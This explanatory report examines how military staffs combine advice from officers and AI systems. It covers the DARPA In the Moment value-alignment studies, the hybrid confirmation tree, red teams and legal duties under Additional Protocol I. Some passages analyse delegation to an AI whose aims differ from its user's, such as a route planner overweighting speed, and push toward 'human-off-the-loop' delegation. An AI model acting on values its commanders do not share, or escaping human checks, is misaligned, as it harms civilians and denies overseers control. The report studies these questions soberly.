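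The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. When questions are linked in this way, no rule can do all of the following: accept any answers the advisers give, as long as each adviser is consistent; treat the advisers equally; settle every question by the same method, using only the answers to that question; and always produce combined answers that are complete and consistent.

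A staff must therefore choose whether to count advisers' opinions on the conditions or on the strike itself, and the choice affects which errors the staff makes. Suppose each adviser judges each condition correctly 70 per cent of the time, and all their errors are unrelated. The table shows how often each method would support a strike.

| The true situation | Counting opinions on each condition | Counting opinions on the strike |
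|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 61% | 49% |
| Only one holds | 17% | 11% |
| Neither holds | 5% | 2% |

Counting the advisers' opinions on each condition for a strike approves more justified strikes than counting their recommendations, but also more unjustified ones. Counting recommendations is safer if a wrong strike is much worse than a missed opportunity.

Estimating probabilities is better than using either count. If each condition was as likely as not to hold before the advisers answered, two yeses and one no from advisers this accurate give it a 70 per cent chance of holding. If the conditions are independent, the chance that both hold is 49 per cent. A commander who needs 75 per cent certainty should not strike, even though a majority of the advisers accepted each condition.

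This calculation treats "acceptable harm" as a fact, but it is partly a value judgment. The fires officer may have answered no because of a forecast that 30 civilians would die, when the others expected five. The commander can combine those forecasts like any others. But if all three expect five deaths and the fires officer considers five too many, evidence about the ammunition store can't settle the disagreement, and someone with the authority to set the limit has to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

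### Commanders do not count votes

A commander could object that none of this matters in a headquarters, because the staff advises and one person decides. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect way to share power over how plans are ranked, but armed forces deliberately leave that power with the commander. A commander who ranks the plans personally is what Arrow called a dictator, so the theorem presents no obstacle.

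The objection applies to the final decision but not to much of what leads to it. Before the commander sees a recommendation, the staff have already added up the scores for each criterion in a decision matrix. A commander who approves the plan with the best total without asking how the staff reached it, or who goes along with four staff sections because they outnumber the fifth, has let a voting rule decide.

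The commander's own aims can conflict just as the advisers do. Suppose the commander wants few casualties, a quick result and low fuel use. If plan A is best on casualties, B on speed and C on fuel, ranking the plans by each aim can produce the same cycle as the advisers' rankings did, even though only one person is in charge. The commander can break the cycle by deciding, at least roughly, how much extra delay or fuel use they would accept to avoid a casualty.

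A commander whose aims are that settled can use advisers for facts alone. The advisers estimate each plan's chance of success, casualties and duration. The commander uses the methods for combining facts to merge these estimates, then chooses a plan according to his or her own aims. The two officers who disagreed about the dawn attack would both report a 60 per cent chance of success, and a commander with a threshold of 50 per cent would attack.

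But advisers often offer a recommendation without the estimates behind it, and some can't supply them. An experienced officer may sense that a valley is dangerous without being able to put a number on the risk. A commander who discards the officer's recommendation because it isn't a fact also loses the warning. It is better to treat the recommendation as evidence that the officer has noticed something, and to try to find out what. Advisers who know that only their estimates count may also distort them to get the plan they prefer.

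The other difficulty is stating the aims, and military writers disagree about how far numbers can express them. Brender advises planners to leave out what they cannot measure, such as public sentiment or the enemy's resolve, because combat can affect it only indirectly. Gallitelli partly blames a similar habit for the American failure in Vietnam, where the count of enemy dead became the measure of success. According to the general and historian Douglas Kinnard, whom Gallitelli cites, only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure.

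Both have a point, depending on the decision. A planner loses little by ignoring public sentiment when choosing between two ways to suppress an air defence battery, as in Brender's example of artillery that would keep the battery quiet for 60 minutes and a deception that would do so for 30. In a decision about whether to fight inside a town, public sentiment could matter more than anything in the table, and leaving it out gives it a weight of zero. A staff officer might notice the omission and mention it, but software that receives only the table has no input indicating that anything is missing.

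### Whose values does the machine's advice contain?

An officer who has worked with a commander for months has some idea of what the commander would sacrifice to save a day. A machine's recommendation also reflects values, but these can come from the people who wrote its training text, the people who rated its answers, the developers who wrote its instructions, and the user who phrased the question. If an engineer defines a good plan as one that destroys the most targets for the fewest losses, every recommendation will reflect that definition.

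*ALIGN* (2025), which presents a system for comparing language models with different instructions, gives an example of this. A thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, and the model must decide whom to treat first. With no special instructions, it chose the thief because the thief's injuries were more serious. When instructed to give great weight to what people morally deserve, the same model chose the other patient on the same facts.

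Most doctors would probably prefer the model's default answer, which is to treat the worst injured first, but that answer also expresses a value. It conflicts with saving as many people as possible when one severe case would use up the supplies needed for three others. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of medical scenarios whose answers are each labelled with the value they express, such as fairness, risk aversion or keeping to protocol. An army could put questions like these to a model before using it, to find out what it tends to favour. However, most of the scenarios test one value at a time, and hard decisions in war usually involve several conflicting values.

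A machine can be useful to a commander without sharing all of their values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyses when a person should hand decisions to an AI whose aims differ somewhat from their own. Handing over every kind of decision requires almost perfect agreement on values and complete trust in the AI's judgment. But the AI can be worth using for one kind of decision, despite significant differences in values, if it is accurate enough or can find options the person could not.

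Suppose a commander chooses the wrong supply route in 20 cases out of 100 because of mistakes about roads and weather. A machine makes such mistakes in only 5, but it gives too much weight to speed and picks a route the commander would reject in 8 more. The machine still chooses routes better than the commander, with at most 13 bad choices. In a decision about shelling a town, the same preference for speed could lead to many deaths, and knowing more about roads would do little to make up for that.

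### In the Moment

The largest military attempt to give machines a chosen person's values is In the Moment, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA (2022) announced that the programme was for difficult decisions with no agreed right answer that developers could check a machine's choices against. Turek (2024), the programme's manager, defines trust for this purpose as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The first phase dealt with battlefield triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first.

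Researchers first give medics a series of hard choices to find out what they favour. One measure is whether a medic would treat several moderately injured patients instead of one severely injured patient if that saved more lives. Developers then set an AI to make choices in a similar way. The medics see decisions by anonymous decision-makers, some like themselves and some not, and say how far they trust each one. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by the contractor Kitware, describes one design in which a language model scores each option against the relevant values and a separate statistical model makes the recommendation. It presents this as a way to keep evaluation separate from choice. A commander could also change the values without changing the assessment of the options.

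*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test with 32 participants, including military medics, doctors and nurses, in which similarity between person and machine did not significantly predict trust. The researchers had asked only about 12 questions per value, though they estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. In the next study, similarity predicted trust and delegation when the value was saving the most lives, but not when it was the patients' later quality of life. The researchers then changed how they scored people's values and found an effect for both in the same data. The new scoring method may well be better, but trying another method after a disappointing result gives researchers more chances to find an effect, so the finding should be tested on new data.

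The strongest evidence comes from a study of 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. McVay, de Visser and colleagues report in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* that people trusted an AI more when its choices resembled theirs. The correlation was about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When participants had to pick between an AI set to their own values and one with no such setting, they picked the first 85 per cent of the time. Because they had to pick one of the two AIs, this result doesn't show how many would have preferred to decide for themselves.

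British military medics took part in similar trials in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, by the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes the design but gives no results. The researchers told the participants only afterwards that they had been judging an AI.

Trust is also a questionable goal when the values are in doubt. McVay and colleagues measured how much medics favoured patients from their own unit and how much they considered whether a patient was to blame for the situation. A medic who favours comrades would presumably trust a machine that does the same. If two patients have equal injuries, some other factor has to decide who is treated first. But if their injuries differ, the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. An army should then want the machine to depart from the medic's preference, even if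 the medic trusts it less as a result.

Armies would also have to decide whose values a machine adviser should follow. If each medic's machine follows that medic's own values, two soldiers with identical wounds may get different treatment at neighbouring aid stations. This already happens without machines, but software could make these differences permanent or remove them. For a planning tool, the natural choice is the values of the commander responsible for the plan, rather than those of the staff officer who types the question. The settings would then have to change whenever the commander, the mission or the limits set by higher headquarters changed.

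A machine that shares the commander's values should still be free to recommend something the commander dislikes, because that is how it passes on a fact the commander has missed. Civilians seem to appreciate such advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants most often chose the one that argued from the participant's values but recommended against the decision those values favoured. It received 40 per cent of the choices, compared with about 31 per cent for the adviser that matched both the participant's values and the favoured decision.

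When participants considered giving the advisers new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that matched both their values and their preferred decision. They also rejected all the advisers more often, in 38 per cent of choices when the AI would act on the person's behalf, compared with 12 per cent when it would only advise. In the Moment is moving towards that kind of delegation in its second phase, which concerns cybersecurity. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the aim as "human-off-the-loop delegation". According to Kitware, DARPA wants people to hand over 85 per cent of decisions, up from 60 per cent in the first phase. Park and colleagues' participants refused to delegate more than a third of the time, even though they had little at stake and the machines shared their values, their preferred decision or both.

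## By what procedure should disagreement between humans and machines be settled?

Suppose a headquarters has one officer and one machine to identify the convoy. It can show the officer the machine's label and let the officer decide. It can ask the officer to write down a judgment before seeing the label, then let the officer revise it. Or it can have the officer and the machine judge separately, and bring in another officer only if they disagree. The video and the advisers are the same in each case, but the procedures differ in how often they lead to the right answer. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, forecasting and online experiments, and only a few studies used military tasks.

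### Showing the advice to the person who decides

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different kinds of score. On average, people with a machine's help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The average result therefore did not show complementarity, which means that humans and machines together are more accurate than either alone.

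The result depended on whether people or the machine performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the machine was better, the combination fell short of the machine alone by 0.54. One experiment in the review used the same design for several tasks. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the machine 73 per cent, and people with the machine's advice 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent respectively. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the machine is wrong.

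In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the machine's advice. The averages therefore describe one procedure and are weak evidence about others. They also set a demanding standard, because a commander often doesn't know beforehand which adviser will be better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find, read and code 420 papers. They found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is promising for staff work, but the experiments that divided the work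 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Who should judge first?

An officer who has already seen the machine's label may find it hard to judge the video independently. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of online shopping, found that AI summaries of customer reviews swayed people more when they read the summary before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence whether people read them first or second.

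AI advice can also hide an officer's ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the advice had this effect even when it was wrong. Paying participants for accuracy made them more willing to admit they didn't know, but still less willing than people who had seen no advice. This matters because an officer who admits to not knowing gives the commander a reason to send a patrol.

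Hiding the label may not be enough. *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University's research institute, INSS, argues that software which ranks and filters data already limits independent human judgment. An officer who sees only the ten seconds of video the machine picked out has not judged independently of it.

If the officer commits to an answer first, the label can't influence it, but the officer must still decide whether to change it. Kahn and colleagues used this order with the West Point cadets, who seldom changed their answers. Other people change theirs too readily. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which participants identified a target as enemy or ally and then heard a robot's random opinion. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent.

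*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to reject its advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, though less so when the software gave explanations. Training officers to trust machines more would keep them from rejecting good advice, but it would also lead them to accept more bad advice unless they learned to recognise it.

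### The hybrid confirmation tree

Another solution is a hybrid confirmation tree, which doesn't require officers to judge the machine's advice. An officer and a machine answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second officer decides the answer without seeing the machine's advice.

Let h be the probability that an officer is right and m the probability that the machine is right, and suppose that all their errors are unrelated. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

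- The officer and the machine are both right, with probability h × m.
- The first officer is right, the machine is wrong and the second officer is right, with probability h × (1−m) × h.
- The first officer is wrong, the machine is right and the second officer is right, with probability (1−h) × m × h.

The tree's accuracy is the sum of the three:

accuracy = hm + h²(1−m) + h(1−h)m

If a second officer decides whenever the first officer and the machine disagree, the decision is right 82.6 per cent of the time (0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168). This assumes that each officer is right 70 per cent of the time, the machine is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The first officer and the machine disagree in 38 per cent of cases, so the procedure uses 1.38 officers on average. A majority vote of three such officers, with the third voting only if the first two differ, is right 78.4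 per cent of the time and uses 2.42 officers on average.

The tree works like a majority vote among two officers and a machine, except that it skips the second officer when that vote could not change the result. It is more accurate than one officer whenever the machine is right more than half the time, and more accurate than three officers voting whenever the machine is more accurate than an officer. But like any such vote, it is less accurate than the machine alone if the machine is accurate enough. With these officers, the threshold is about 84 per cent, and with a machine at 90 per cent the tree reaches only 86.8 per cent.

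The tree's answers also vary in reliability. If the officer and the 80 per cent machine agree about the convoy, they are right 90 per cent of the time. If they disagree and the second officer sides with the machine, the answer is right 80 per cent of the time. If both officers contradict the machine, the answer is right only 58 per cent of the time. A commander who needs 75 per cent certainty before firing should therefore ask how each adviser voted as well as what the verdict was.

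### Testing the tree

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the usual procedure, in which a person sees the machine's advice and decides. The comparison used ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos, news headlines and criminal rearrest, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data.

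The difference came from how each procedure handled disagreement:

| When the machine disagreed with the first human | Person who saw the advice | Second human in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | Adopted its view in 34% of cases | Sided with it in 71% |
| Machine wrong | Rejected its view in 80% of cases | Rejected it in 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the machine was right. This protected them from its mistakes, but when the machine disagreed, it was right more often (21 per cent of all cases) than wrong (13 per cent). In every 100 cases, the tree therefore gained about eight right answers by accepting good advice and lost about four by accepting bad advice. Judging by the 47 per cent figure, cases that mislead machines are often hard for people too.

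If the officers in the convoy example responded to advice as these participants did, the procedures would compare as follows:

| Procedure | Accuracy with an 80% machine | Accuracy with a 90% machine | Average number of officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| One officer who sees the machine's advice | 75% | 78% | 1 |
| Three officers voting | 78% | 78% | 2.42 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 83% | 87% | 1.38 or 1.34 |
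| Machine alone | 80% | 90% | 0 |

An officer who sees the advice does better than one who doesn't, but wastes much of what the machine offers.

Even when the machine explained its advice, the tree usually did better. Berger and colleagues examined 16 such conditions, and the tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three failures came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people were right 51 per cent of the time. Asking a second officer to settle a dispute does not help if that officer can do no better than guess.

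The tree's advantage over machine advice generally depends on the second human's skill. When the second human was one of the best performers, the tree beat machine advice by 17 points for the weakest first humans and by 5.6 points for the strongest. When the second human was one of the worst, people would have done slightly better with machine advice. A headquarters could let junior officers give the first judgment and save its most experienced officer for disagreements.

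In another 2026 paper, Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasts. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a vote of three humans, by 2 to 10 points, and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six, even where the machine was only slightly better than people.

Correlated errors explain much of this. Suppose that half the time the second officer gives the same answer as the first because they think alike, and otherwise judges independently. By the formula in that paper, the tree's accuracy with the machine that is right 80 per cent of the time drops from 82.6 to 76.3 per cent, which is worse than the machine alone. Three officers who think alike to the same degree would be right only 72 per cent of the time by voting.

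### When the person settling the dispute sees the advice

Neither study was a live trial. Berger and colleagues used a computer to combine judgments that people had already made alone, so nobody serving as the second human knew there was a dispute. In a real headquarters, the second officer would probably guess that there was one and might ask what the machine had concluded.

Breast screening offers a more realistic test. In the British screening programme, two people normally read each mammogram, and others arbitrate if they disagree. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI for 45,602 women whose later health they knew. Pairs of human readers who could see what the AI had marked then arbitrated disagreements.

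The final decisions were about as accurate as those of an all-human process. Before arbitration, however, the human reader or the AI had flagged 34 per cent of the cancers that doctors did not detect until the next round of screening, compared with 13 per cent for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8 and 5.5 per cent. The arbiters had rejected most of the AI's early warnings, and overruled it in 93 cases where it had correctly called for further tests. They sometimes had good grounds, because the researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of those cases, and in 36 of the 84 the AI had marked the wrong place.

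*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar wariness in four radiologists who reviewed readings by an AI or a colleague. Their odds of correcting a mistake were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. They corrected 19.1 per cent of errors when they knew the source of the first reading, and 13.6 per cent when they did not. If an officer has to review advice openly, it helps to tell the officer where the advice came from.

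Withholding both sides' reasons from the second officer prevents a bad argument from swaying that officer, but it also keeps out useful information. For example, the first officer may know that refugees have permission to use the road tonight, and a vote would ignore this. A staff could have the second officer record a separate judgment, then read the reasons on both sides and explain any change of mind. This would preserve most of the tree's independence while still using facts that only one adviser has. None of these studies tested this procedure.

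### From screening to war

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers into five quite different types of team and questioned whether findings from one type hold for another. A wartime headquarters differs from a screening clinic even more than these types differ from each other, so findings from the clinic may not hold there.

Time is the most obvious difference. The first officer and the machine can work simultaneously, so only disagreements cause delay. The Patriot crew in 2003 had a minute, so a second officer could have helped only by judging alongside the first from the start, which would require two officers for every decision. Target lists allow more time for each decision but involve many more decisions. If a machine proposes 1,000 targets a day and officers disagree with 38 per cent of them, settling the 380 disputes at ten minutes each would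 take about 63 hours of officers' time a day.

A staff also needs a rule for disputes that it cannot settle in time. With the 80 per cent machine, a commander who follows the tree would attack 83 per cent of military convoys and 17 per cent of civilian ones. If the commander fires only when the first officer and the machine both classify a convoy as military, the figures fall to 56 and 6 per cent. Holding fire is the better default when hitting refugees would be much worse than letting trucks through, but it may not be when an incoming missile could sink the ship.

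Long watches may favour simple advice, though. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a simulated search for undersea threats in which machine cues did not improve detection when operators were alert, but detection with the cues did not get worse as operators tired. Officers too tired to judge well alone would weaken the tree at both human stages.

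Many military questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose only one of four plans is right, and people and machines spread their mistakes evenly over the other three. The officer who is right 70 per cent of the time and the machine that is right 80 per cent of the time would then agree in 58 per cent of cases, and 97 per cent of the plans they agreed on would be right. But in about 11 per cent of cases the two officers and the machine would all choose different plans, and the tree would give no answer. Berger and colleagues expect the tree to work for multiple-choice and open-ended problems but have not tested this. When the answer is a number, the staff can average the estimates instead. On questions of value, a second officer only adds another opinion.

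The most serious problem is that an enemy who learns how the machine works can try to make it wrong. The tree gives some protection against this. If camouflage cuts the machine's accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent, a commander who follows only the machine is right 60 per cent of the time, while one who follows the tree is right 74 per cent of the time. But if the enemy fools the machine every time, the tree is right only when both officers are, which is 49 per cent of the time. One officer who ignored the machine would do better, at 70 per cent.

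*Beyond AI advice* gives a rough idea of when to abandon the tree. Compared with showing people the machine's advice, the tree gained 10.4 points when the machine was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong. The two procedures would therefore do equally well if the machine was right about 53 per cent of the time, and the tree would do worse below that. This assumes that people react to a deceived machine as they do to an ordinary one.

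If officers record their judgments before seeing the machine's advice, a rise in disagreement can also warn that the machine has become less accurate. Showing them the advice first would tend to suppress this warning. Officers who are right 70 per cent of the time should disagree with a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time in 38 per cent of cases. If the machine's accuracy fell to 50 per cent, they would disagree in half of cases, and if it were always wrong, in 70 per cent. A staff that records first judgments can notice the rise within a hundred or so cases, without waiting to learn what was in any of the convoys. The staff would miss a deception that also fooled the officers, or one that the enemy saved for a single important day.

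### Multiple advocacy

The tree is for choosing between answers that somebody has already put forward. A commander may also need someone to propose a different plan and argue for it. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) set out a system for American presidents called multiple advocacy. Under this system, the president should make sure that someone argues for each serious option, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and have someone watch for faults in the process.

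George wanted the president's national security assistant to manage the debate without also advising the president on policy or carrying out decisions, because these roles would conflict. US Army practice departs from this, because the chief of staff both runs the planning process and decides what to recommend if the staff cannot agree. A chief of staff who favours one plan can unintentionally give other plans less time or a worse place in the briefing. A commander could reduce this risk by having a different officer argue for the plan that the chief rejected.

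Machines increase the difference in resources. A program that produces ten polished plans in seconds can crowd out an officer with one rough sketch. Under George's principle, the officer should have the same software to develop the sketch and as much of the commander's time as the program gets.

The evidence for multiple advocacy comes mainly from history. In *Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler* (1972), George listed the Indochina crisis of 1954 and the Cuban missile crisis among the cases where it had been useful. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), a review of the following three decades of research, concluded that such practices had helped uncover avoidable errors. It also found that governments had applied them unevenly, which makes them hard to evaluate. Success stories are also weak evidence because presidents may hold an open debate when they have more time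 or when the problem is easier.

A larger study confirms that the mix of advisers affects decisions. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,685 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers, and estimated how hawkish 1,134 decision-makers were. The more hawks dominated a debate, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after accounting for the president's own views. The study did not show which choices were right. But if several staff sections all use a model that leans towards escalation, the effect is similar to adding several hawks to the commander's staff.

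Group discussion alone may not correct shared leanings. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* suggests that some biases found in individuals also appear in groups. There is less laboratory evidence on staffs. George discusses an experiment with 58 simulated budget committees, each made up of three business students, that decided by majority or unanimity. None had a leader who heard the argument and then decided, as a commander does in a headquarters. George also expected short, stressful crises to make multiple advocacy harder when leaders needed it most.

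### Red teams and machine critics

A commander who cannot find a real opponent of the favoured plan can appoint a red team, a group ordered to attack the plan, play the enemy or look for another reading of the evidence. The group that gave a low estimate before the Abbottabad raid was a red team.

A red team's specific objections can be useful, but its overall verdict is very weak evidence of whether a plan is bad. Suppose a team rejects 95 of 100 bad plans and 90 of 100 good ones. If a plan is as likely to be bad as good, a rejection raises the probability that it is bad only from 50 to 51 per cent. Now suppose the team finds a specific fault that others can check, such as a bridge too weak for tanks, in 60 of 100 bad plans and 10 of 100 good ones. Such a finding raises the probability from 50 to 86 per cent. The commander should therefore ask a red team for facts and weak assumptions and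 pay little attention to whether it approves of the plan.

Appointed critics also lose influence over time. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* cites an account of how officials "domesticated" the devil's advocates in debates over Vietnam. The officials came to expect the objections and were no longer troubled by them. The 2002 review found that devil's advocacy helped somewhat against conformity, despite serious difficulties in practice. This modest support comes from foreign policy rather than from military staffs.

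Assigning the job to a machine avoids some of these difficulties. Software has no career to protect, and a staff can run it on every plan, including minor ones that would never justify a red team. But it can produce fluent objections to a good plan as easily as to a bad one, and the staff could miss an important objection among many trivial ones.

If a model drafted a plan, the staff should use a different model to criticise it, because in the civilian fact-checking tests a second model helped most when its errors differed from the first model's. But a dissenting machine can also make people less likely to follow good advice, as it did in the experiment with panels of machine advisers.

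Warnings against a particular option can do harm too. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested an AI that told people which treatments to avoid for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When it wrongly warned against good treatments, the share of participants choosing them fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent, although overall this kind of advice, good or bad, changed decisions little. A machine critic in a headquarters should therefore have to name the fact or assumption it disputes, so that an officer can check it before anyone drops the plan.

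### Smaller staffs

All these procedures need people, whether a second officer, an advocate for the rejected plan or a red team. Yet a main attraction of military AI is that it could make staffs smaller. In the US Army staff college trial described in Small Wars Journal, two students with AI agents did much of the work of 14.

Richards and Arrington argue that a smaller headquarters can disperse more easily and gives off fewer radio signals for the enemy to find, but may be less able to cope if it loses a network link or a section head in the middle of a crisis. They would therefore let AI shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, but keep most of the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it.

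The tree partly fits this compromise. It needs 43 per cent fewer officers' judgments than a vote among three officers, so some reduction is possible without losing accuracy. But it needs at least two competent officers in each field at any hour, so a headquarters that works in two shifts would need four logistics officers to run it round the clock. If it keeps only one per shift, that officer alone has to settle every disagreement with the machine. At the rates in the Berger data, accuracy would then fall from 83 to 75 per cent, which is worse than following the machine.

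Breast screening shows that AI can reduce routine work while increasing the number of disputes to settle. In the study by Warren and colleagues, AI reduced first and second readings by 46 per cent but increased arbitrations by 53 per cent. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 40 per cent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* similarly reports 32 per cent less reading time and 60 per cent more arbitration readings. A military staff that cut its officers in proportion to the routine work saved would have too few to settle the extra disputes.

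Officers also have to learn the skills they need to settle disputes. Berger and colleagues warn that people's skills may decline if they mainly accept or reject a machine's advice. A captain who has never worked out a fuel estimate unaided will be a poor judge of whether the machine's estimate is wrong. Having junior officers make the first judgment in the tree would keep them in practice, but it would also require keeping some posts that the software could otherwise replace.

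Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to use one headquarters to test different staff designs. In some exercises there, planners could feed the machine false data to see whether a smaller staff still has someone able to notice.

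## Who is responsible when a commander follows one adviser against another?

If a commander attacks a convoy on a machine's advice, against the advice of two officers, and the trucks turn out to have been carrying refugees, investigators will have to decide who was at fault. Under the law of war, the commander's responsibility depends mainly on what he or she could have known and checked before the attack. Software changes what a commander can know and check. It also widens the inquiry to include people outside the headquarters who built, tested or approved the software, or connected it to old data.

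### Precautions before an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties apply to planners as well as the person who gives the order, so a staff officer who puts a target on a list without checking it may also break the law.

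The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. But the Red Cross and most states regard the main precautions as customary law, which binds every state. The UN mission that investigated the Minab strike judged the United States by whether it had done everything feasible to verify the target.

Several states have declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. They have also declared which information counts when somebody judges a commander's decision. The declarations, which WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes in its treaty database, differ in wording:

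| State | Information that counts |
|---|---|
| Austria | Information "actually available" at the time |
| Germany | All information available to the person at the time, without hindsight |
| United Kingdom | Information from all sources "reasonably available" at the time |
| Canada | Information "reasonably available" at the time, and nothing that came to light later |
| Belgium | Relevant information that was available and that the commander could feasibly obtain |

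These differences could matter if the commander never opened a warning stored in a database. Under Austria's wording, the commander might argue that the warning was not actually available. Belgium's wording would also require investigators to ask whether the commander could have obtained it. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because Article 57 requires an effort to verify the target, so a commander should not be able to escape blame by choosing not to look.

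### What a warning or its absence is worth

A warning on the commander's screen is clearly available information. The commander may decide not to act on it, but needs a good reason. Suppose a list contains 1,000 targets, 20 of which have changed from military to civilian use since analysts last checked. The software warns that the record is out of date for 80 per cent of those 20 targets and 20 per cent of the others. It produces 212 warnings, but only 16 concern targets that have changed. A warning therefore raises the chance that a target is civilian from 2 to 7.5 per cent.

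A commander has a duty to make feasible checks, even when the warnings that call for them are usually false. If an analyst needs ten minutes to look at recent satellite images of each target, checking all 212 takes about 35 hours of work. A staff that has weeks to prepare a target list can easily do that. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so a ten-minute check would not have been feasible.

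The absence of a warning can be evidence too. In this example, only four of the 788 targets without a warning have changed, or about 0.5 per cent. But if the software doesn't check how old its records are, the risk is still 2 per cent when there is no warning. A commander has to know what the software checks for before relying on the absence of a warning.

Software can also raise the standard that a commander has to meet. A commander with an hour to decide could not reasonably have consulted nine years of satellite images if searching them would take a team a week. If software can search them in a minute, failing to run the search is much harder to defend. But a program that produces thousands of documents in an hour has not made them all reasonably available, because nobody could read them in time.

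A commander does not necessarily break the law by relying on a machine's wrong label. If the software had done well in similar conditions and there was no sign of an error, the commander may have acted lawfully even though civilians died. But if test results available before the attack showed that the software was right only half the time under cloud, a commander who used it on a cloudy day should have known that.

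Disagreement between advisers can have legal consequences. Article 52 requires an attacker to presume that a school, house or other normally civilian building is not being used for military purposes if there is doubt. The article does not specify how much doubt is enough. Britain interprets a similar rule about people as applying only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and as not overriding the duty to protect the commander's own troops. If an analyst believes that a building is a school and a database lists it as a barracks, the commander cannot just average the two and attack. The disagreement is a reason to verify the target, and if substantial doubt remains, the presumption applies.

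New advice may also arrive after the order. Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Britain understands this duty to cover only people with the authority and practical ability to stop the attack. France requires normal diligence, based on the information available to the person deciding on the attack. If a machine relabels a target from military to civilian while a missile is in flight, the correction is of little use to a junior analyst who cannot stop the strike. A headquarters should therefore send such corrections directly to someone who can.

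### Policies on human judgment

The best-known American policy covers weapons and largely leaves out advice. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a US government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no fixed level that suits every case.

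The boundary is awkward because the directive treats identifying targets and pointing them out to an operator as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. It therefore covers software built into a missile battery, but apparently not a separate program that recommends the same target to the same officer. The department's broader ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, apply to both. They keep people responsible for using AI and require that relevant personnel be able to audit its methods and data sources.

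The directive may have changed since then. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the memorandum also calls for annual reviews and keeps commanders at every level personally accountable. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision support systems, and questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyse the risks.

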